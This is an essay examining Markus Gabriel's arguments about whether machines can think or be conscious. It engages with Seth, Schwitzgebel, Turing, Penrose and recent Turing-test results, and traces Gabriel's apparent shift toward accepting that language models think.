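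He then argues that even single cells work to stay alive, by constantly rebuilding themselves. Some nerve cells may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, we can't separate a brain cell's signals from the work it does to survive as neatly as we can separate a program from the computer that runs it.

Seth doesn't claim to have shown that conscious AI is impossible, and he says his case may be wrong. Even so, it would considerably strengthen the third step of Gabriel's argument. Gabriel could adopt what Seth says about bodies, but he would need a different account of perception. Seth describes perception as a "controlled hallucination", while Gabriel insists that it puts us directly in touch with real things and isn't a hallucination of any kind.

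Schwitzgebel thinks arguments of this kind show why a link between life and consciousness is attractive, but don't show that lifeless things can't be conscious. He also doubts that only organisms can maintain themselves. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, replaces its faulty parts, repairs its shell and builds copies of itself. It wouldn't renew itself chemically, as a cell does, but he thinks it would meet the minimum conditions for a self-maintaining system.

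Schwitzgebel is just as critical of a popular argument for the other side, in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person still behaves normally and reports no change, so supposedly the silicon brain is conscious. He replies that the person would report no change even if consciousness had faded, because the chips would guarantee the same reports. Such chips may also be impossible to make. Brain cells respond to blood flow and to gases that drift through their membranes, so perhaps only another brain cell could do exactly the same job.

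Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness probably doesn't require a biology very like ours. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be suspicious if only creatures with our kind of nerve cells were conscious. Gabriel can agree, since aliens with hydraulic brains would still be alive. He could also count Schwitzgebel's robot as alive if it really maintained itself as an organism does. Seth takes a view like this, allowing that conscious AI might be possible if it were alive in some relevant sense, and that it needn't be made of carbon compounds. But then the lifelessness of the robot's parts would no longer matter to Gabriel, just as it doesn't matter that the atoms in our own bodies are lifeless.

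## Would a machine that talks like a person count as thinking for Gabriel?

Until at least 2022, Gabriel held that even a machine that talked exactly like a person would be only a model of a thinker. He has since apparently changed his mind about thinking, though not about consciousness. Two people have reported him saying recently that language models think.

### Gabriel's answer to Turing

Gabriel discussed the Turing test by name in a 2022 interview, Li and Gabriel's *Diverse Cultures, Universal Capacities*. When Yue Li suggested that passing the test doesn't make something a real language user, he replied "Absolutely!" He granted that AI systems might pass and already translated German into Chinese better than he could, but he called all of this performance. He didn't discuss Turing's game in detail, so any fuller answer is a reconstruction, mostly from his 2021 chapter.

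In the chapter, Gabriel says that robots might at most become "zombies", and only in the distant future. In philosophy, a zombie is usually an exact physical copy of a person that has no consciousness. Gabriel uses the word more loosely, for something whose behaviour we could hardly distinguish from a person's. He thinks AI seems intelligent because we project our own intelligence onto it.

Gabriel can therefore reply to Turing that a fooled judge has mistaken a machine for a living thing. Turing kept the witnesses out of sight, so the judge can't check whether each one is an organism, which Gabriel considers the best evidence.

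### Meeting Ishiguro's robot

In 2018 a Japanese television crew filmed Gabriel with the engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro and one of his Geminoids, robots built to look like people. Gabriel asked, "Can I touch it?" He then touched its right hand and, very briefly, its face. He described it as an absent-minded, neutral guy. Four years later Li asked him whether the near-handshake had been a moment of confusion.

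Gabriel gave two explanations. He was being considerate towards Ishiguro, who has a different relationship with the robot, as one might be careful with a child's puppet. He was also reacting as any human would to something with a human shape and skin. He compared this reaction with hearing a computer-generated voice, which sounds as if someone is talking. He thinks nobody is, and he corrects the impression. In his 2021 chapter, he concludes that destroying his garden robot would wrong him, but could no more wrong the robot than taking a handful of sand could wrong a beach.

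Turing's polite convention was to assume that everyone thinks. Gabriel's visit shows that one can be polite without assuming this. But Turing could ask how Gabriel knows that Ishiguro thinks and the Geminoid doesn't. This is awkward for Gabriel, because he says in his chapter that we know consciousness by being conscious, and that we can't sort conscious things from the rest by observation alone.

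Gabriel's answer is that he and Ishiguro are the same kind of animal. He told Li that the capacity to have a picture of oneself has a biological basis and is the same in China and Bavaria, so he doesn't need to infer Ishiguro's mind from how Ishiguro talks. This is a good reason to believe that Ishiguro thinks, but unless thinking requires biology, it is no reason to deny that the Geminoid does. Biological externalism was supposed to establish that requirement.

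Gabriel was more tentative about this than his chapter suggests. He told Li that the first impression is sometimes right and the correction wrong, and that his view of robots as mere objects is a fallible claim. His example of a successful correction came from when he caught Covid. He was inclined to think he hadn't caught it because he'd had a booster, but he knew that boosters don't always work and corrected himself before he had any symptoms. A Covid test can show whether that correction was right, but nobody has a test like that for thinking, which is why Turing proposed a game.

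### A route to Munich

Gabriel calls AI systems thought-models, simplified models of human thinking that don't themselves think. He gave Li the example of Google Maps. You could walk through the Black Forest for weeks without finding out how far it is from Freiburg to Munich, while the app shows the distance at once. But the app contains only a model of the Black Forest, just as the Michelin map is only a model of France. Similarly, a chess program can find patterns in Gabriel's play that no human would notice, but he calls it an incredibly good model of a chess player, not a better player.

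The same journey illustrates his two kinds of intelligence. Undemanding intelligence is speed at solving a given problem, which he thinks is what AI researchers measure. If the problem is finding the quickest road to Munich, the app beats any driver with a paper map. It can also learn in Gabriel's sense, because working out individual trips can make it better at the more general problem of predicting traffic.

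Intelligence in the demanding sense means changing the problem through an understanding of oneself as a thinker. For example, a woman about to drive to Munich for a meeting might wonder why she has spent ten minutes comparing motorways, realise that she always treats turning up in person as a sign of being serious, and suggest a phone call instead. Noticing how she had been thinking let her replace the problem of how to get to Munich with the problem of how to reach an agreement.

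The example also shows why the distinction is hard to draw. A language model asked for the best route might well suggest a phone call too, and it would then have changed the problem just as the woman did. Gabriel would have to say that the model hadn't understood anything about itself in doing so, and that this self-understanding separates the two kinds of intelligence.

Gabriel's definitions also shift. In the 2021 chapter, undemanding intelligence is a capacity that any "system" might have. When he defined intelligence for Li a year later, he made it the capacity of an animal, which excludes the app regardless of what it does. He then concluded that humans are already becoming superintelligent. With a smartphone, he gets from Freiburg to Munich faster than Heidegger could on foot, so he counts as more intelligent.

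### The appeal to Penrose

Gabriel cites mathematical physicist Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) to show that demanding forms of intelligence aren't a matter of following rules. Penrose's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that a machine could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so she can't just be following those rules.

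Gabriel says that Penrose has "shown" this, but most philosophers and logicians disagree. The mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She can easily know this about simple rules, but if a very complicated set of rules described everything she does in mathematics, she might have no way of knowing whether it was consistent, and then she would be no better off than the machine. Turing considered an earlier version of Penrose's argument in 1950 and replied that although any particular machine has limits, people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

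Even if Penrose were right, his argument would not be enough for Gabriel. It is about whether mathematical insight follows rules, and someone could have an insight that followed no rules without seeing herself as a thinker.

### What happened when machines took the test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the game with 284 people, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited online. A judge exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, in 56 per cent.

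Jones and Bergen included two weaker systems for comparison. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested without the persona, won 21 per cent. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's remarks back into questions, won 23 per cent. GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent without the persona, still above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast.

These results partly support Gabriel. Telling GPT-4.5 to use slang roughly doubled its score, presumably without doubling its understanding, so the score depends heavily on impersonation. ELIZA also won some games, which suggests that some judges needed very little evidence to conclude that they were talking to a person.

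But projection can't explain why GPT-4.5 did so much better than ELIZA. The judges came from the same groups and were presumably just as ready to project in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the machines wrote. Gabriel never denied this. He had already conceded that machines might pass, and he can attribute the difference to GPT-4.5 being a far better model of a speaker. So the result doesn't refute him, but "projection" now explains much less than it seemed to in 2021. It might explain why we feel that somebody is there, but not how the answers came to be good. An article in Scientific American says that chatbots have aced Turing's test, but criticizes the test for leaving out the problem of consciousness.

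### A new construction

A hard mathematical proof is better evidence of thinking than small talk, because using slang doesn't help a machine produce one. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

Imagine a network in which you have to colour every point, and each link has a rule that lets you work out the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if you hit a contradiction. The conjecture concerns networks where the best colouring breaks a few rules. It holds that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish such a network from one where every colouring breaks almost all the rules. This means that no efficient method can do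 it in general unless a huge class of apparently difficult problems can also be solved efficiently.

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Gabriel's chapter describes intelligence in the demanding sense as finding a new solution space for an inherited problem. The conjecture was certainly inherited, and a construction that surprised an expert like Moshkovitz looks like a new solution space, if that phrase has a definite meaning.

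Gabriel also requires that the thinker find the construction through an understanding of herself as a creative thinker, and nothing in the proof shows that the model had one. But it is hard to see why a mathematician would need one either. She may think about networks for months and never about herself. If she can find the construction that way, such discoveries don't depend on self-understanding, and Gabriel's definition combines two abilities that can exist separately. If he insists that she must have had some tacit grasp of her own thinking, he needs a reason other than its being a machine to say that the model had none.

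The proof weakens Penrose's argument less than one might expect. OpenAI also released a version of it for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and in principle a computer could find any such proof by trying every possible one in order of length. So no single theorem could refute Penrose, whose argument is about everything mathematicians can do. But trying every proof would take impractically long, and the model used a much cleverer method. People who found Penrose plausible because inventing a construction doesn't feel like computing have lost that reason.

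Gabriel could still say that the proof matters only because people care about the conjecture. *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI*, an essay on the ethics of AI, treats human beings as the ultimate source of value. That may be right, but it explains why the proof is worth having and doesn't settle whether producing it involved thinking, since a mathematician who worked only for the prize money would still have been thinking.

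### From "bullshit engine" to "these things think"

Gabriel has become steadily more generous in his comments on language models. In 2022 he told Li that he wanted to acknowledge the technology's progress while keeping the "good old 1980s position" that it isn't real AI. He added that algorithms are more consistent than human judges but don't really judge, and so don't do ethics.

According to the blogger gsohn (2026), in *Der Irrtum gehört zur Intelligenz*, Gabriel's book *Sense, Nonsense, and Subjectivity* (2024) calls ChatGPT a "bullshit engine", meaning that plausible language is not the same as knowledge. The insult fits a distinction Gabriel makes in the introduction to the German edition, *Sinn und Unsinn* (2026). A sentence can be false, but only a subject who is trying to know something can be wrong. If a machine in Turing's game gives a sum that is out by a hundred in order to seem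 human, its answer is false, but the machine isn't wrong about the sum, as a person who gave the same answer would be.

Gabriel took a different tone with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann at the philosophy festival phil.cologne. According to *We Do Not Know*, an October 2025 report in Das Goetheanum, he began with his usual contrast between a simulation and the real thing, saying that pointing at a Mediterranean beach on a map isn't relaxing. But he suspected that simulating thought was different, and said "These things think." When the moderator asked about survival and adaptation, Gabriel called that the "old line of AI philosophy" and quoted the American philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. He again asked whether something that can't have a problem can be intelligent, but this time he didn't want to base his argument on it.

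Gabriel asked whether processing thoughts might be thinking, even if no living being does it. He and Kehlmann associated the view that only living things think with Gottlob Frege, and the view that thinking can go on by itself with Hegel. Gabriel said Hegel's view looked promising, but he and Kehlmann both declined to give a final verdict and denied that AI is conscious.

In an extract from *Ethische Intelligenz* (Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, January 2026), Gabriel cites the philosopher Ned Block's description of language models as "autocomplete functions on steroids" and argues that it overlooks emotion. When a couple argue about who takes out the rubbish, they are never arguing only about the rubbish. People express their feelings in nearly everything they write, often without noticing, so a system that finds patterns in their writing also finds patterns in their feelings. Gabriel concludes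 that AI is turning from a knowledge system into an emotional intelligence.

Gabriel's explanation, in Lüber's July profile, is that a model turns a whole book into a mathematical "space of meaning" rather than reading it line by line. Roughly, the model represents words and passages as long lists of numbers, and passages that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. A complaint about the rubbish might get similar numbers to other complaints about feeling taken for granted, even if they have no words in common.

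### Has he changed his mind?

One could read all this as the old view in friendlier language. Working out how somebody feels is a problem, and a system that solves it quickly has undemanding intelligence about emotions, whether or not it feels anything. The newspaper extract partly supports this reading. Gabriel puts "knows" in quotation marks when he writes that nobody "knows" us better than AI systems. He also says that the models can't take part in the bodily side of human relationships, such as touch and eye contact, and can only simulate the way people mirror each other's emotions. Undemanding intelligence is a measure of efficiency, and in the headline to Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, he says that AI systems are more efficient than people can ever hope to be.

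This reading can't account for "These things think." In 2018 Gabriel denied that computers think at all. He also writes in the extract that philosophers' attempts to draw lines AI will never cross look like desperate incantations, which would be odd if he were still drawing such a line himself. In June 2026 he joined a panel discussion at phil.cologne, and according to the headline of a report by Bos, in *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“*, he wants to leave moral questions to AI, a position far from the claim that algorithms don't do ethics.

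The most direct evidence is in Jelinek's blog essay *Can AI Scale Ethics?*. Jelinek reports that Gabriel now attributes to a "previous Markus" the view that a model of thinking doesn't think, just as a map isn't the territory. According to Jelinek, Gabriel now says that language models think without being conscious. Jelinek's reason is that some models are also examples of what they model, as a model aircraft is still an aircraft. The calculator example supports the same objection to Gabriel's map of France.

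Both statements that models think come from other people's accounts of Gabriel's views. Das Goetheanum is the magazine of anthroposophy, a spiritual movement with its own interest in thinking without a body, and Jelinek uses Gabriel's reversal to introduce his own theory. Still, the two accounts agree on the main point, and the extract in Gabriel's own words also suggests it, so a real change of mind is the better explanation.

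If Gabriel now accepts that some machines think, he has given up the last step of his old argument, that what isn't conscious doesn't think. He can still apply the rest of the argument to consciousness, but he can no longer say that "thinking" refers to something with essentially biological preconditions. On Jelinek's account, he is persuaded by models' ability to discover relations and produce new forms, which is closer to the Unique Games proof than to fooling a judge in five minutes. So he can agree that some machines think and still reject the imitation game as the test. Turing expected educated opinion to accept talk of thinking machines by the end of the twentieth century, about 25 years before Gabriel did.
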